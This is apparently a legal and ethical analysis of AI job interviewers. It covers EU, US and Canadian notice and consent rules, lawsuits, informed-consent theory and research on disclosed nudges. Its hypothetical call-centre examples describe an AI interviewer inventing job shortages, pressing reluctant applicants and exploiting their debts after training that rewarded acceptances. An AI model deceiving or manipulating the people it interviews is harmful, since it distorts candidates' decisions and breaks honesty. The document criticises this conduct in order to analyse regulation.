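*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets these conditions. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

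Suppose an applicant for the call-centre job hesitates about working night shifts. The AI interviewer repeats the question three times, adds that colleagues will otherwise have to cover, and claims that only two places are left when there are 40. The applicant then agrees to work nights.

The claim about the two places is deceptive, so it probably meets the first condition. Repeating the question is a harder case because the applicant can see what the interviewer is doing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing. But the Act's introductory text also mentions techniques that people are aware of and still can't control or resist. Strong enough open pressure might therefore count, which would make the legal test broader than the philosophical view that manipulation has to be hidden.

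The ban covers effects as well as aims, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads it as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required. If an employer trained its interviewer only to raise acceptances and the interviewer began inventing shortages, the employer couldn't safely rely on the defense that it never asked for them.

The second condition requires evidence that the technique changed a decision. One applicant can rarely prove this, but it might be possible to prove it from an employer's records. Suppose the interviewer makes the false claim to half of the applicants, chosen at random, and 72% of them accept night shifts, compared with 60% of the others. About 12 in every 100 applicants who heard the claim then made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, although nobody can tell which 12. The Act protects groups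 as well as individuals, so a regulator could reasonably use a figure like this as evidence.

A higher acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that an AI interviewer manipulated candidates, because accurate information about pay might raise the rate just as much. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which leaves people able to decide for themselves. The introductory text of the EU AI Act says that ordinary commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. An employer that describes a job attractively and accurately is therefore unlikely to violate Article 5.

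Most pushy interviews would probably not meet the third condition. If the applicant dislikes the night shifts and leaves after a week, they have lost some sleep and perhaps some income, which a court may well not consider significant. The harm would be more serious if they had given up a secure job or moved to another city. It would also be easier to show if they had told the interviewer about an illness that night work makes worse. The guidelines consider how severe the harm is and how easily it can be undone, and both depend more on the applicant's circumstances than on what the interviewer said.

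### Exploiting a candidate's situation

Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban applies even without a manipulative or deceptive technique, but only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

This ban suits hiring better in some ways, because many candidates badly need work. According to the Commission's guidelines, the social or economic category mainly concerns lasting circumstances, but temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also count. Interviewing an unemployed person doesn't in itself exploit their situation. The case would be stronger if the interviewer responded to an applicant's mention of unpaid rent by pressing them to accept a lower wage than it offered others.

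An interviewer could do this even if nobody instructed it to consider rent. A system trained on past acceptances might learn that people who mention debts give in more easily. An auditor could test for this using simulated candidates with identical skills but different financial troubles, comparing what the interviewer offers them and how often it repeats itself.

### Reading emotions and detecting lies

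Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets "work" to include the hiring process, so the ban covers job candidates. A regulator could enforce this ban more easily than the ban on manipulation because it wouldn't have to prove distortion or harm.

The rule's main limit is that the guidelines apply it only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and not to systems that analyse only written text. A voice interviewer that detected anxiety in an applicant's tone and used it to decide when to press would probably break the rule, but a text interviewer could infer the same anxiety from "I'm not sure I can manage nights" without breaking it. The simulated sympathy in the call-centre example could also fall outside the rule, since an interviewer can say "That sounds difficult" without measuring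 anyone's emotions.

The platform in Lakhiwal and colleagues' experiments, which calculated an "affinity" score from facial movements, is harder to classify. Its supplier could argue that politeness and trustworthiness are character traits rather than emotions. An employer in the EU would take a considerable risk by relying on that argument, especially if the system rated those traits by inferring emotions such as contempt.

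California will have a similar ban from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees*. The bill, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), stops employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states. It may cover emotions inferred from text, which the European ban leaves out, because it isn't limited to faces and voices. But it defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer", which seems to exclude outside applicants. An employee interviewed by an AI for a promotion would therefore have a better claim to protection than an outside applicant for the same post.

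In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking applicants to take lie-detector tests. The Act's definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices that give an opinion on someone's honesty. An employer that warns candidates "our AI can hear when you're lying" may therefore be admitting to an illegal test or, if the claim is false, misleading them.

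### Notice that an AI is involved

The main notice rules have different triggers, and some have not started yet.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | What people must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since 2 August 2026 | A system that interacts directly with people | That they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Starts 2 December 2027 | High-risk AI that makes or assists decisions about people | That the employer is using such a system on them |
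| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | A tool whose scores or rankings largely drive the decision | That the employer will use it, and what qualifications and characteristics it assesses |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | In force since 1 January 2026 | AI used in recruitment, hiring, promotion and some other decisions | That the employer is using AI for these purposes |
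| California privacy regulations | Employers must comply from 1 January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Its purpose, how it works, and rights to opt out or see information about its use |
| Ontario, Employment Standards Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | AI that screens, assesses or selects applicants | That the employer uses AI, in the public job advertisement |

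Several of these rules depend on what the AI does with the answers rather than whether it asks the questions. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, an AI interviewer called Anna questioned applicants and a human recruiter judged them. An employer with the same arrangement in New York City might owe no notice under Local Law 144, because Anna gave no score or recommendation. In the EU, applicants would have to know that Anna was an AI, regardless of who judged them.

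### The European notice duties

Article 50 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design the interviewer so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. An opening sentence on the phone, like Anna's, can satisfy this rule. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the 2026 amendments did not change the general start date for these transparency duties.

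The Act lists systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. Under Article 26, an employer that uses one to make or assist a decision must tell candidates so. Before using one on existing staff, the employer must also inform workers' representatives. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. A supplier might claim this exemption for an interviewer that only collects answers, but the exemption would not apply if the system profiled candidates, for example by using their answers to predict how reliable they are.

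Regulation 2026/1744 postponed Article 26 and the other main duties for hiring systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then will come under those duties only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older AI interviewer for years without giving candidates the new notice.

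Deciding what counts as a significant change could be difficult. Replacing an interviewer's language model may leave the screen, the questions and the contract unchanged but could still make the interviewer much pushier, as Wuttke and colleagues' experience with GPT-5 suggests.

### New York City, Illinois and Ontario

New York City's Local Law 144 gives candidates the most notice, at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool. The city's rules let employers post this notice on the jobs page of their website, so a candidate may never see it. The notice must also explain how to request another selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to offer one.

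The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer can often avoid the law by giving the score no more weight than the résumé.

The law also requires a yearly bias audit, which compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 40% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 36/40, or 0.9. The audit can reveal that an interviewer's influence harms one group more than another, but an interviewer that misled everyone equally could still have a ratio of 1 for every group.

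*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because officials had misrouted complaints. Since January 2026, the city has opened investigations on its own initiative and issued its first real fines. Employers that ignore the notice rule therefore face more risk than they did a year ago, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

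The Illinois amendment also makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. It requires notice to an "employee", although the uses it lists include recruitment and hiring. Read literally, it would not require employers to notify outside applicants about AI used in their own hiring, so an employer would be wise to tell them too.

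Ontario requires employers with at least 25 employees to tell people that they use AI to assess applicants before those people apply, when they have the best chance to look elsewhere. But a one-sentence disclosure could describe either a program that sorts résumés or a half-hour conversation with a machine. Candidates who don't object to AI sorting their résumés may still want to know if it will interview them.

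### California and Colorado

The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that California finalised two sets of AI regulations in 2025. The civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools, including those that analyse faces, voices or word choice in online interviews. They require employers to keep records for four years but create no general duty to notify candidates.

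The notice duty in the table comes from the privacy regulations and covers businesses above certain size or data thresholds. A business must give the notice before it uses the technology and must state a specific purpose, so a phrase like "to improve our services" is not enough. The duty doesn't apply if a person makes the decision and that person understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. An employer whose managers merely approve the AI's shortlist may have trouble claiming this exemption.

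California's legislature tried to go further in 2025 with SB 7, which would have required written notice to job applicants as well as employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", according to HR Dive. The law firm Fisher Phillips says in *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) that the next version, SB 947, dropped advance notice in response.

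Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal, not hiring (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the result, and the employee must receive written notice when they learn of the decision.

This law could still apply to some AI interviews. Suppose a shop's AI interviewer asks an employee the same accusing question about missing stock six times, and the system rates the answers as evasive. If the manager relied mainly on that rating to dismiss the employee, someone would have to check it against other evidence, such as the employee's work or what witnesses said. The employer would have to give notice that it had relied on an automated system, and the employee could ask for a description of the data the system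 used. But the notice would come after the interview, and it wouldn't have to mention the repeated question.

Colorado's law is less settled. Its 2024 AI Act requires employers to tell people before using a high-risk system to make, or substantially influence, an important decision about them, including one about a job. After a rejection, the employer must give reasons and usually a chance to appeal. But legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they considered rewriting it, so employers there should check the current text.

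### Where employers need consent

A consent rule goes further than a notice requirement because the employer cannot proceed unless the candidate agrees. The best-known example in hiring is the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020. It covers employers that ask applicants to record video interviews and use AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent.

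The law was written for recordings. It doesn't cover a text chat or phone call with an AI interviewer, and it may not cover a live video call, even though a live interviewer can influence candidates in more ways. Applicants also agree only to let the AI evaluate them, not to let it influence them.

An employer may not use AI to evaluate applicants who refuse consent, but the Act doesn't require it to evaluate them another way. The employer could presumably reject them for not completing the process, unless another law prevented this. Applicants who consent can later require the employer to delete their video within 30 days of the request.

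Maryland's narrower rule, also from 2020, bars employers from using facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. The waiver must state the applicant's name, the date, their consent and whether they have read it. Employers need no waiver for an AI interviewer that analyses only speech, however much it influences the applicant.

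Illinois also requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, which can include a face scan or a voiceprint. They must explain in writing why they are collecting the data and for how long, then get a written release. In employment, the statute accepts a release that the employee signs "as a condition of employment", so the law can treat someone as having agreed even if they would have lost the job by refusing.

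### Why European law distrusts a candidate's consent

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. According to its introductory text, consent shouldn't be the basis for using someone's data where there is a clear imbalance of power.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, considers it problematic in its 2020 guidelines on consent for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, because they are unlikely to give it freely. The mention of future employees makes this relevant to job candidates, although a candidate with several offers is in a better position to refuse than one who has been out of work for a year.

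The Board allows exceptions when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew will be working in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there for permission to film them. Anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day and is not penalized. The hiring equivalent would be an AI interview offered alongside a human one that was just as early, convenient and likely to lead to a job.

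European employers may still be able to interview candidates with AI without relying on consent. The GDPR allows other grounds for using personal data, such as the employer's legitimate interests or steps that a person has requested before signing a contract. An employer relying on one of these grounds must still tell candidates what data it uses and why. A box marked "I consent" may mislead them by suggesting that they have a choice.

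Consent matters more if no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. The GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions. But an employer relying on it would have to show that the candidate was free to refuse, and regulators doubt that candidates are.

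### What the lawsuits have decided

Neither of the two best-known American lawsuits over AI hiring has established a duty to tell candidates about an AI interviewer's influence on them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening software from Workday, a supplier of HR systems, discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims. The judge also held, according to Mills, that California's discrimination law could apply to jobs in other states if the alleged conduct came from Workday's operations in California.

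That ruling lets the case continue but doesn't find that Workday discriminated. It concerns who may be liable for unfair screening and doesn't address notice to candidates. It could still affect candidates indirectly, because a supplier facing claims of its own has more reason to keep records of the questions its system asked and how it scored the answers.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is more directly about disclosure. The plaintiffs, who sued in California in January 2026, say that Eightfold gathers data on applicants from sources such as social media and scores their likely fit for a job. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, just like a firm that runs background checks. As of October 2026, Mills reported no ruling on this theory.

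If the plaintiffs win, candidates could gain significant protections. When the federal Act applies, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and must get their written authorisation. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. They can also dispute mistakes in the report.

The theory may be less useful against a supplier that only interviews people. The federal Act excludes reports that contain only the reporting company's own dealings with the person, and the supplier could argue that an interview transcript is such a report. That defence would be weaker if the supplier combined the answers with data from elsewhere. In either case, the applicant would learn what the report contained but might not learn that a leading question had produced the answer in it.

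### The missing duty to disclose influence

None of these rules expressly requires employers to tell candidates that an AI interviewer is trying to influence them. Some require employers to disclose that candidates are dealing with an AI, and others to disclose that the AI will assess them or which characteristics it will consider. Article 5 bans extreme forms of influence in the EU, but it doesn't require employers to disclose the milder forms that remain legal.

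The GDPR may come closest to requiring employers to disclose persuasion, because they must tell people the purposes for which they use personal data. Suppose an AI interviewer learns that an applicant is saving for a house and uses this to make the extra pay for night shifts sound more attractive. The employer is then using that answer partly to persuade the applicant, which "to assess your application" doesn't describe. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the employer should have disclosed the persuasion. California's requirement to state a specific purpose might support a similar argument, but only when the technology largely replaces a human decision.

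However, the duty to state purposes wouldn't clearly apply to an interviewer that gives every applicant the same one-sided sales pitch, because it isn't using anyone's answers to persuade them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that complying with data-protection law can help show compliance with the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation, but that doesn't create a duty to tell candidates about the persuasion.

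Laws against false statements cover some of the ways an AI interviewer could influence candidates. California's Labor Code, for example, has long prohibited using knowingly false claims about a job, such as its pay or how long it will last, to persuade people to move for work. An AI interviewer that invented a bonus to attract someone from another state could make the employer liable for double damages. The law wouldn't help someone who moved because the interviewer praised them, repeatedly mentioned a real bonus and never mentioned the night shifts.

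A call centre could therefore announce its use of AI in the job advertisement, give ten business days' notice, list the qualities it assesses, pass a bias audit and obtain a signed consent form. Its interviewer could then say at the start that it is an AI, mention the pay supplement first, and sound pleased whenever an applicant agreed to work nights. If what the interviewer said was true and caused no significant harm, the employer would probably have complied with every notice and consent rule described here, even though it had not told applicants that the interviewer was designed to get them to agree.

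## What valid consent and honest disclosure would require

Medical ethicists have long distinguished a signature on a consent form from real permission. Much of their discussion starts from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, with Nancy King, 1986).

### Two meanings of consent

Writers on medical consent usually list five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp accept these as what hospital rules ask for, but not as a definition of informed consent. A doctor who needs an operation, for example, may already know everything relevant and could give informed consent without any disclosure.

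*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* distinguishes two meanings of "informed consent". In the first, a person intentionally authorises someone else to do something, with substantial understanding and without much control by others. In the second, consent is a procedure that satisfies an institution's rules. In one of the book's examples, a nineteen-year-old decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her twin, in a state where nobody under 21 can legally consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but the hospital doesn't have legally effective consent. In hiring, the opposite failure is more likely, where the paperwork is in order but the candidate hasn't authorised anything.

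Going along with something isn't enough to authorise it. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders to a child who doesn't resist a spanking from the school principal but doesn't give permission for it either.

Consent to an AI interview should also be specific, so that agreeing to one thing doesn't count as agreeing to another, and candidates should be able to withdraw it. Competence is rarely a problem, because most candidates are adults who can decide about jobs for themselves.

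### A candidate who has to click "agree"

Suppose an applicant clicks Agree on the call centre's application page, which says, "This interview uses AI. Click Agree to continue. We cannot consider applicants who do not agree."

**Information.** The page discloses only the use of AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what the particular patient would find relevant. The custom standard would be far too lenient if employers customarily say nothing about influence. The individual standard is too demanding, because the call centre can't know before the interview that the applicant has a son at home at night. The reasonable-person standard fits best, and a reasonable applicant would surely want to know that the employer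 had designed the interviewer to fill the night shift.

A longer disclosure page might not do much to improve candidates' understanding. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed experiments in which researchers told people about a nudge. In several of them, only about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether such poor understanding invalidates consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when someone doesn't understand everything they should have been told. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, also reject the idea that valid consent has to be an autonomous authorisation, and emphasise treating people fairly. These views could excuse an employer that gave a clear explanation to someone who skimmed it, but not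 one that didn't disclose the AI's influence.

**Voluntariness.** Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they consent. An applicant excluded for refusing consent is no worse off than before they applied, so whether the call centre is coercing them depends on what it owes them. If it owes every applicant a fair hearing, excluding those who refuse makes them worse off than they should be. If it owes them nothing, it is only making an offer.

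People can also lack a decent alternative to an offer. The encyclopedia discusses a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some philosophers think he can't consent voluntarily. But the same reasoning implies that a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant drug can't voluntarily consent to take it, which seems wrong. In a variation on the case, the investigators give the drug to everyone, whether or not they join the trial, which makes the decision to join more voluntary. An employer could similarly promise to consider all candidates, including those who refuse the AI interviewer or its attempts to persuade them.

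Candidates may not believe the promise that refusing won't hurt their chances. Similarly, a patient whose own doctor asks them to join a study may fear that refusing will lead to worse care, even if the doctor never suggested it would, and many people think this fear undermines consent. An employer can make the promise more credible by hiding each candidate's choice from whoever makes the hiring decision.

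Valid consent would need to be specific. The applicant's single click seems to cover the recording, the scoring and anything the interviewer says. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving general consent to whatever a doctor thinks best. The call centre could ask for consent to each use separately, but it can't list everything the interviewer will say, because the AI composes its sentences during the conversation. Candidates would have to agree to an aim and a method, such as "the interviewer will argue for night shifts, using facts about the pay and hours".

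Applicants can withdraw by hanging up, but they would lose the chance of the job. For their consent to the steering to be valid, they would need to be able to say "please just ask the questions", continue with a neutral interviewer, and revise any answers they no longer stand by.

The click therefore satisfies the call centre's own rules but fails each of these conditions to some degree. The way an employer asks for consent can weaken it further. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation. An AI interviewer trained to raise acceptances could also get better at persuading people to consent to its influence. It is safer to send a plain written request before the interview, with no box already ticked.

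### Five things an employer could disclose

"We use AI" is only one of the things that an employer could tell candidates. Each of these disclosures lets a candidate do something different:

1. **The interviewer is an AI.** Candidates can ask for a human, or decide not to take part. They also know not to mistake a warm voice for a person's interest in them.
2. **It assesses them.** Candidates can prepare, and can be as careful as they would be in any other test.
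3. **What it scores.** Candidates can choose relevant examples and object to irrelevant criteria. In Lakhiwal and colleagues' experiments, this kind of explanation also reduced faking.
4. **It tries to influence them, towards what and how.** Candidates can discount a one-sided pitch, ask about the drawbacks or decline to hear it.
5. **What it did, told afterwards.** Candidates can correct an answer, complain, or reconsider a job they accepted because of something misleading.

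Michaelsen suggests that a notice meant to prevent manipulation should at least tell people that a nudge is present and what it is meant to achieve. In an interview, even this could mislead candidates and add pressure instead of helping them resist it. "This interviewer will encourage you to work nights" also tells candidates that the employer wants people who will work nights, so they may conclude that refusing will cost them the job. The notice should also say, truthfully, whether the answer counts, for example: "You can apply for day shifts only, and your choice won't affect your score."

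An account given afterwards should describe specifically how the interviewer tried to influence the applicant. The call centre could write, "The interviewer told you that most people we hired had agreed to work nights, but so had most of the people we rejected." A general statement such as "We use best practices to engage candidates" would be useless. The call centre would need to send the account while the applicant could still change their answer, and before anyone used that answer to make a decision.

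### Whether nudges work when people know about them

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If this is true, an employer has to choose between being honest about its nudges and making them as effective as possible. Researchers have since tested the claim, mostly with defaults, the options that apply unless people choose something else.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about their medical care near death. For five treatments, such as dialysis, the form had either the life-prolonging option or the comfort option already selected. Some people learned about these defaults before filling in the form. The others learned afterwards, then filled in a new form with nothing selected. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the treatments.

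| When people learned about the default | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Told before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told afterwards, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that defaults can still work when people know about them. But the difference the default made was about two-fifths smaller among people who knew in advance, so the warning may have weakened it considerably. Participants were unusually well educated and weren't making real medical decisions.

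The last row shows that the default kept about two-thirds of its original effect even after people learned about it and got a fresh form. An employer that explains its steering after the interview therefore can't assume that the explanation has undone the effect, even if candidates may change their answers.

In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reported laboratory experiments in which a default amount encouraged people to contribute to reducing carbon emissions. Telling people about the default's possible influence, its purpose, or both did not significantly change its effect. Michaelsen found the same pattern in most of the studies he reviewed. In one of the exceptions, disclosing a default cut the share of people who gave some of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

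*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, nudges influenced people's choices slightly more when researchers disclosed them, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage is doubtful because it disappeared in the studies that included a group with no nudge and under two of the corrections for publication bias, although a third correction produced a larger effect. Some of the disclosures were also requests, because they openly asked people to help the researchers.

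Disclosure might also seem not to weaken a nudge because the nudge had little effect to begin with. Stehlík (2025) reports in *Signal vs. Noise* that a review of more than 1,600 nudge studies found a small average effect, which was indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. Some nudges may still work well, but disclosure can't weaken one that has no effect. People may also fail to notice the disclosure. In two experiments Michaelsen describes, about a third of participants noticed that an option was already selected, and under 60% noticed even when a notice pointed it out.

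About 88% of the results in Bruns and colleagues' analysis came from defaults, and only two came from field experiments. An AI interviewer is more likely to use praise, the order of facts or claims about what other people chose than defaults. *To follow or not to follow the herd?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2021) tested claims about what other people chose and, according to Michaelsen, found that telling people about the nudge made it less effective at getting them to choose a riskier lottery. Other experiments on this kind of nudge found that disclosure made no difference, so the evidence doesn't settle what would happen if the call centre explained why it was citing the majority.

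Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz propose a test for governments. If people keep following a nudge when they know about it and how it works, that signals that they don't object to the choice. If disclosure stops the nudge working, the government can only use it secretly, which is illegitimate, or openly, which is ineffective. This second part of the test suits hiring well. If candidates stop agreeing to night shifts once they know they are being steered, the employer was relying on their ignorance and has no right to the lost acceptances. But candidates who keep following a disclosed nudge may still object to the choice, because they may be trying to please the employer.

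Disclosure can also change the answers an employer wants to measure, as the AI assessment effect suggests, but saying nothing can change them too. Employers would do better to tell every candidate the same thing and test different wordings. Michaelsen notes that a disclosure can itself work as a nudge, and in one study a message describing a default had at least as large an effect as the default itself.

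### How research interviews handle consent

Researchers routinely ask interviewees for consent, so an employer might borrow their rules. Anthropic's system, Anthropic Interviewer, uses the company's AI model, Claude, to conduct text interviews of 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic (2025) tested it on 1,250 professionals from online platforms for paid tasks. The system drafted an interview plan for human researchers to edit, adapted its questions during the interviews, and helped the researchers analyse the transcripts. All participants gave informed consent for Anthropic to analyse their answers and publish the transcripts.

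For sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic tells participants that it collects their answers and associated account data. It may publish their answers without identifying details or share them with outside researchers and journalists, consistent with choices participants make during the session. It may also combine the answers with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude. Under a supplementary privacy policy, Anthropic may also use answers to improve its products and train models. As legal grounds for this, it cites consent (where it has asked for it), scientific research and legitimate interests.

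These notices explain more about what happens to the answers than about how the interviewer might affect them. Anthropic gave the system hypotheses about each group in its first test, and acknowledges that people may have answered differently because they knew an AI was asking about AI. The company later used the system to interview nearly 81,000 people, and Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) object in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* that it didn't specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions. They add that human researchers can reflect publicly on how they may have shaped an interview, while the AI interviewer can't. This lack of disclosure matters less than it would in a job interview, because Anthropic's aim was to learn people's views, not to change them.

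Research ethics sometimes permits deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes psychology studies that begin while participants think they are still waiting for a different experiment. Some bioethicists accept some of these studies, although the philosopher Sissela Bok condemned them. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study has significant value and couldn't work without it. Researchers must then debrief participants, explaining the deception as early as is feasible, and let them withdraw their data.

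Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, asked 17 people with experience of qualitative research to interview a researcher who was playing a part. A second researcher joined in with follow-up questions. Participants learned that GPT-4o had written these questions only after giving their opinion of them. When they then discussed the ethics of using AI this way, they saw disclosure as ethically necessary, though some feared it would damage interviewees' trust. The study had itself hidden the use of AI from them, but they had agreed to take part, an ethics board had approved the research, and nobody's job depended on it.

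### Why hiring needs different rules

Candidates who refuse a job interview put their application at risk, which also weakens the other protections of research ethics. Unlike research participants, who can withdraw their data and leave, candidates who withdraw their answers may be withdrawing their application. Debriefing is less useful if the employer has already rejected a candidate because of an answer it got by deception.

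Researchers usually have to convince an ethics board that a deception is worthwhile, but an employer that wants its AI interviewer to fake sympathy can approve the idea itself, even though it stands to gain. The employer also can't rely on research participants' enthusiasm to show how job candidates would feel. In Anthropic's test, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or higher out of 7, but they had chosen to take part and the interview wasn't going to be used against them.

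Research rules may be too strict for the part of the interview where the employer sells the job. A job is a commercial deal, and according to the encyclopedia, the law doesn't require the parties to most commercial transactions to disclose everything relevant or check that the other side has understood it. Candidates also expect some salesmanship. The argument is much weaker for the assessment, where candidates answer personal questions and can't see how the employer uses what they say.

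The encyclopedia's own view is that the need for robust consent is greater when an intervention is risky, has a large impact on someone's life or involves disputed values, and when the person carrying it out has a conflict of interest and little supervision. An AI interviewer can affect a person's income for years, though it poses no physical danger, and an employer with shifts to fill has an obvious conflict of interest. Employers therefore need more than a line in the small print to get valid consent for steering a candidate's decision about a job.

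### Alternatives to consent

Consent depends on candidates reading, understanding and feeling free to refuse. Other protections rely on them less.

**Banning some techniques** protects people who would agree to any terms. Bans suit practices that consent can't justify, such as inventing a shortage of places. Some philosophers think certain rights can't be waived, such as the right not to become a slave, and possibly the right to leave a clinical trial. The right not to be lied to in a job interview matters less, but it may also need to be unwaivable, because employers would otherwise put a waiver in every form. Bans work badly for subtler influences, such as mentioning the pay first.

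Letting applicants choose a human interviewer without penalty makes their agreement to an AI interview more voluntary, as long as the human interview is about as early and convenient. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, 22% of applicants who made a choice picked a human. At that rate, 1,000 applicants would require about 73 hours of 20-minute human interviews, which is substantial but not unreasonable. The offer doesn't remove the influence, however, since a recruiter can also flatter applicants or hide a job's drawbacks.

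**Independent testing** can find effects that no candidate would notice. For example, an auditor can compare thousands of interviews to see whether hearing about the pay first changes candidates' answers. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a security breach. Few patients can assess that risk, so technical and legal safeguards may protect them better than a consent form. The audit would have to be repeated whenever the supplier changed the model, and an auditor paid by the supplier might be reluctant to report problems. Testing also gives the individual candidate no say.

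**Separating recruiting from assessment** seems the most valuable of these. Finishing the assessment before the sales pitch protects the scores, and making the pitch an optional second conversation can protect consent too. Nobody who scores candidates would see the transcript of the second conversation or know who had skipped it. Candidates could then refuse the persuasion without giving up the application, so their agreement would mean much more than it does on the call centre's form. This takes extra time, and it doesn't prevent leading questions in the assessment, which still need testing.

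### The burden on candidates

A strong objection to consent forms is that they make the weaker party responsible for its own protection. Someone who applies to 40 employers and spends six minutes on each form spends four hours on forms whose wording they probably can't change. In Faden and Beauchamp's view, a person who authorises something also takes on some of the responsibility for it, and sometimes all of it if the other side acts carefully. An employer could therefore answer a complaint about its interviewer by pointing out that the candidate had agreed.

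Consent should have a limited role. It can permit an employer to do something that would otherwise intrude on the candidate, but it shouldn't excuse dishonesty or replace testing. The employer would have to show that the candidate understood the request and could refuse it, and would ask for consent only on matters where candidates reasonably differ, such as whether they want a persuasive conversation about the job. A regulator can't make that choice for each candidate, and if consent were abandoned altogether, the employer would make it.

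This reply works only if employers ask rarely. If they asked permission for every rephrased question, candidates would stop reading the requests, so small and helpful influences shouldn't need permission. In the encyclopedia's example, a busy nurse doesn't owe each patient a long explanation of the tiny risks of a blood test, but still may not force a patient who refuses or exploit a patient's ignorance. The same approach suggests four categories for AI interviewers. In the table, "free alternative" means candidates can refuse and still have an equally good chance at the job.

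| Kind of influence | Category | Reason | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining an unclear question, or giving everyone time to think | Acceptable without special notice | It helps people answer without hinting at what to say | Assessors who want identical wording for everyone |
| Stating the job's main benefits and drawbacks when a candidate asks | Acceptable without special notice | Candidates can weigh the facts themselves | Klenk, if the employer gives facts only because they raise acceptances |
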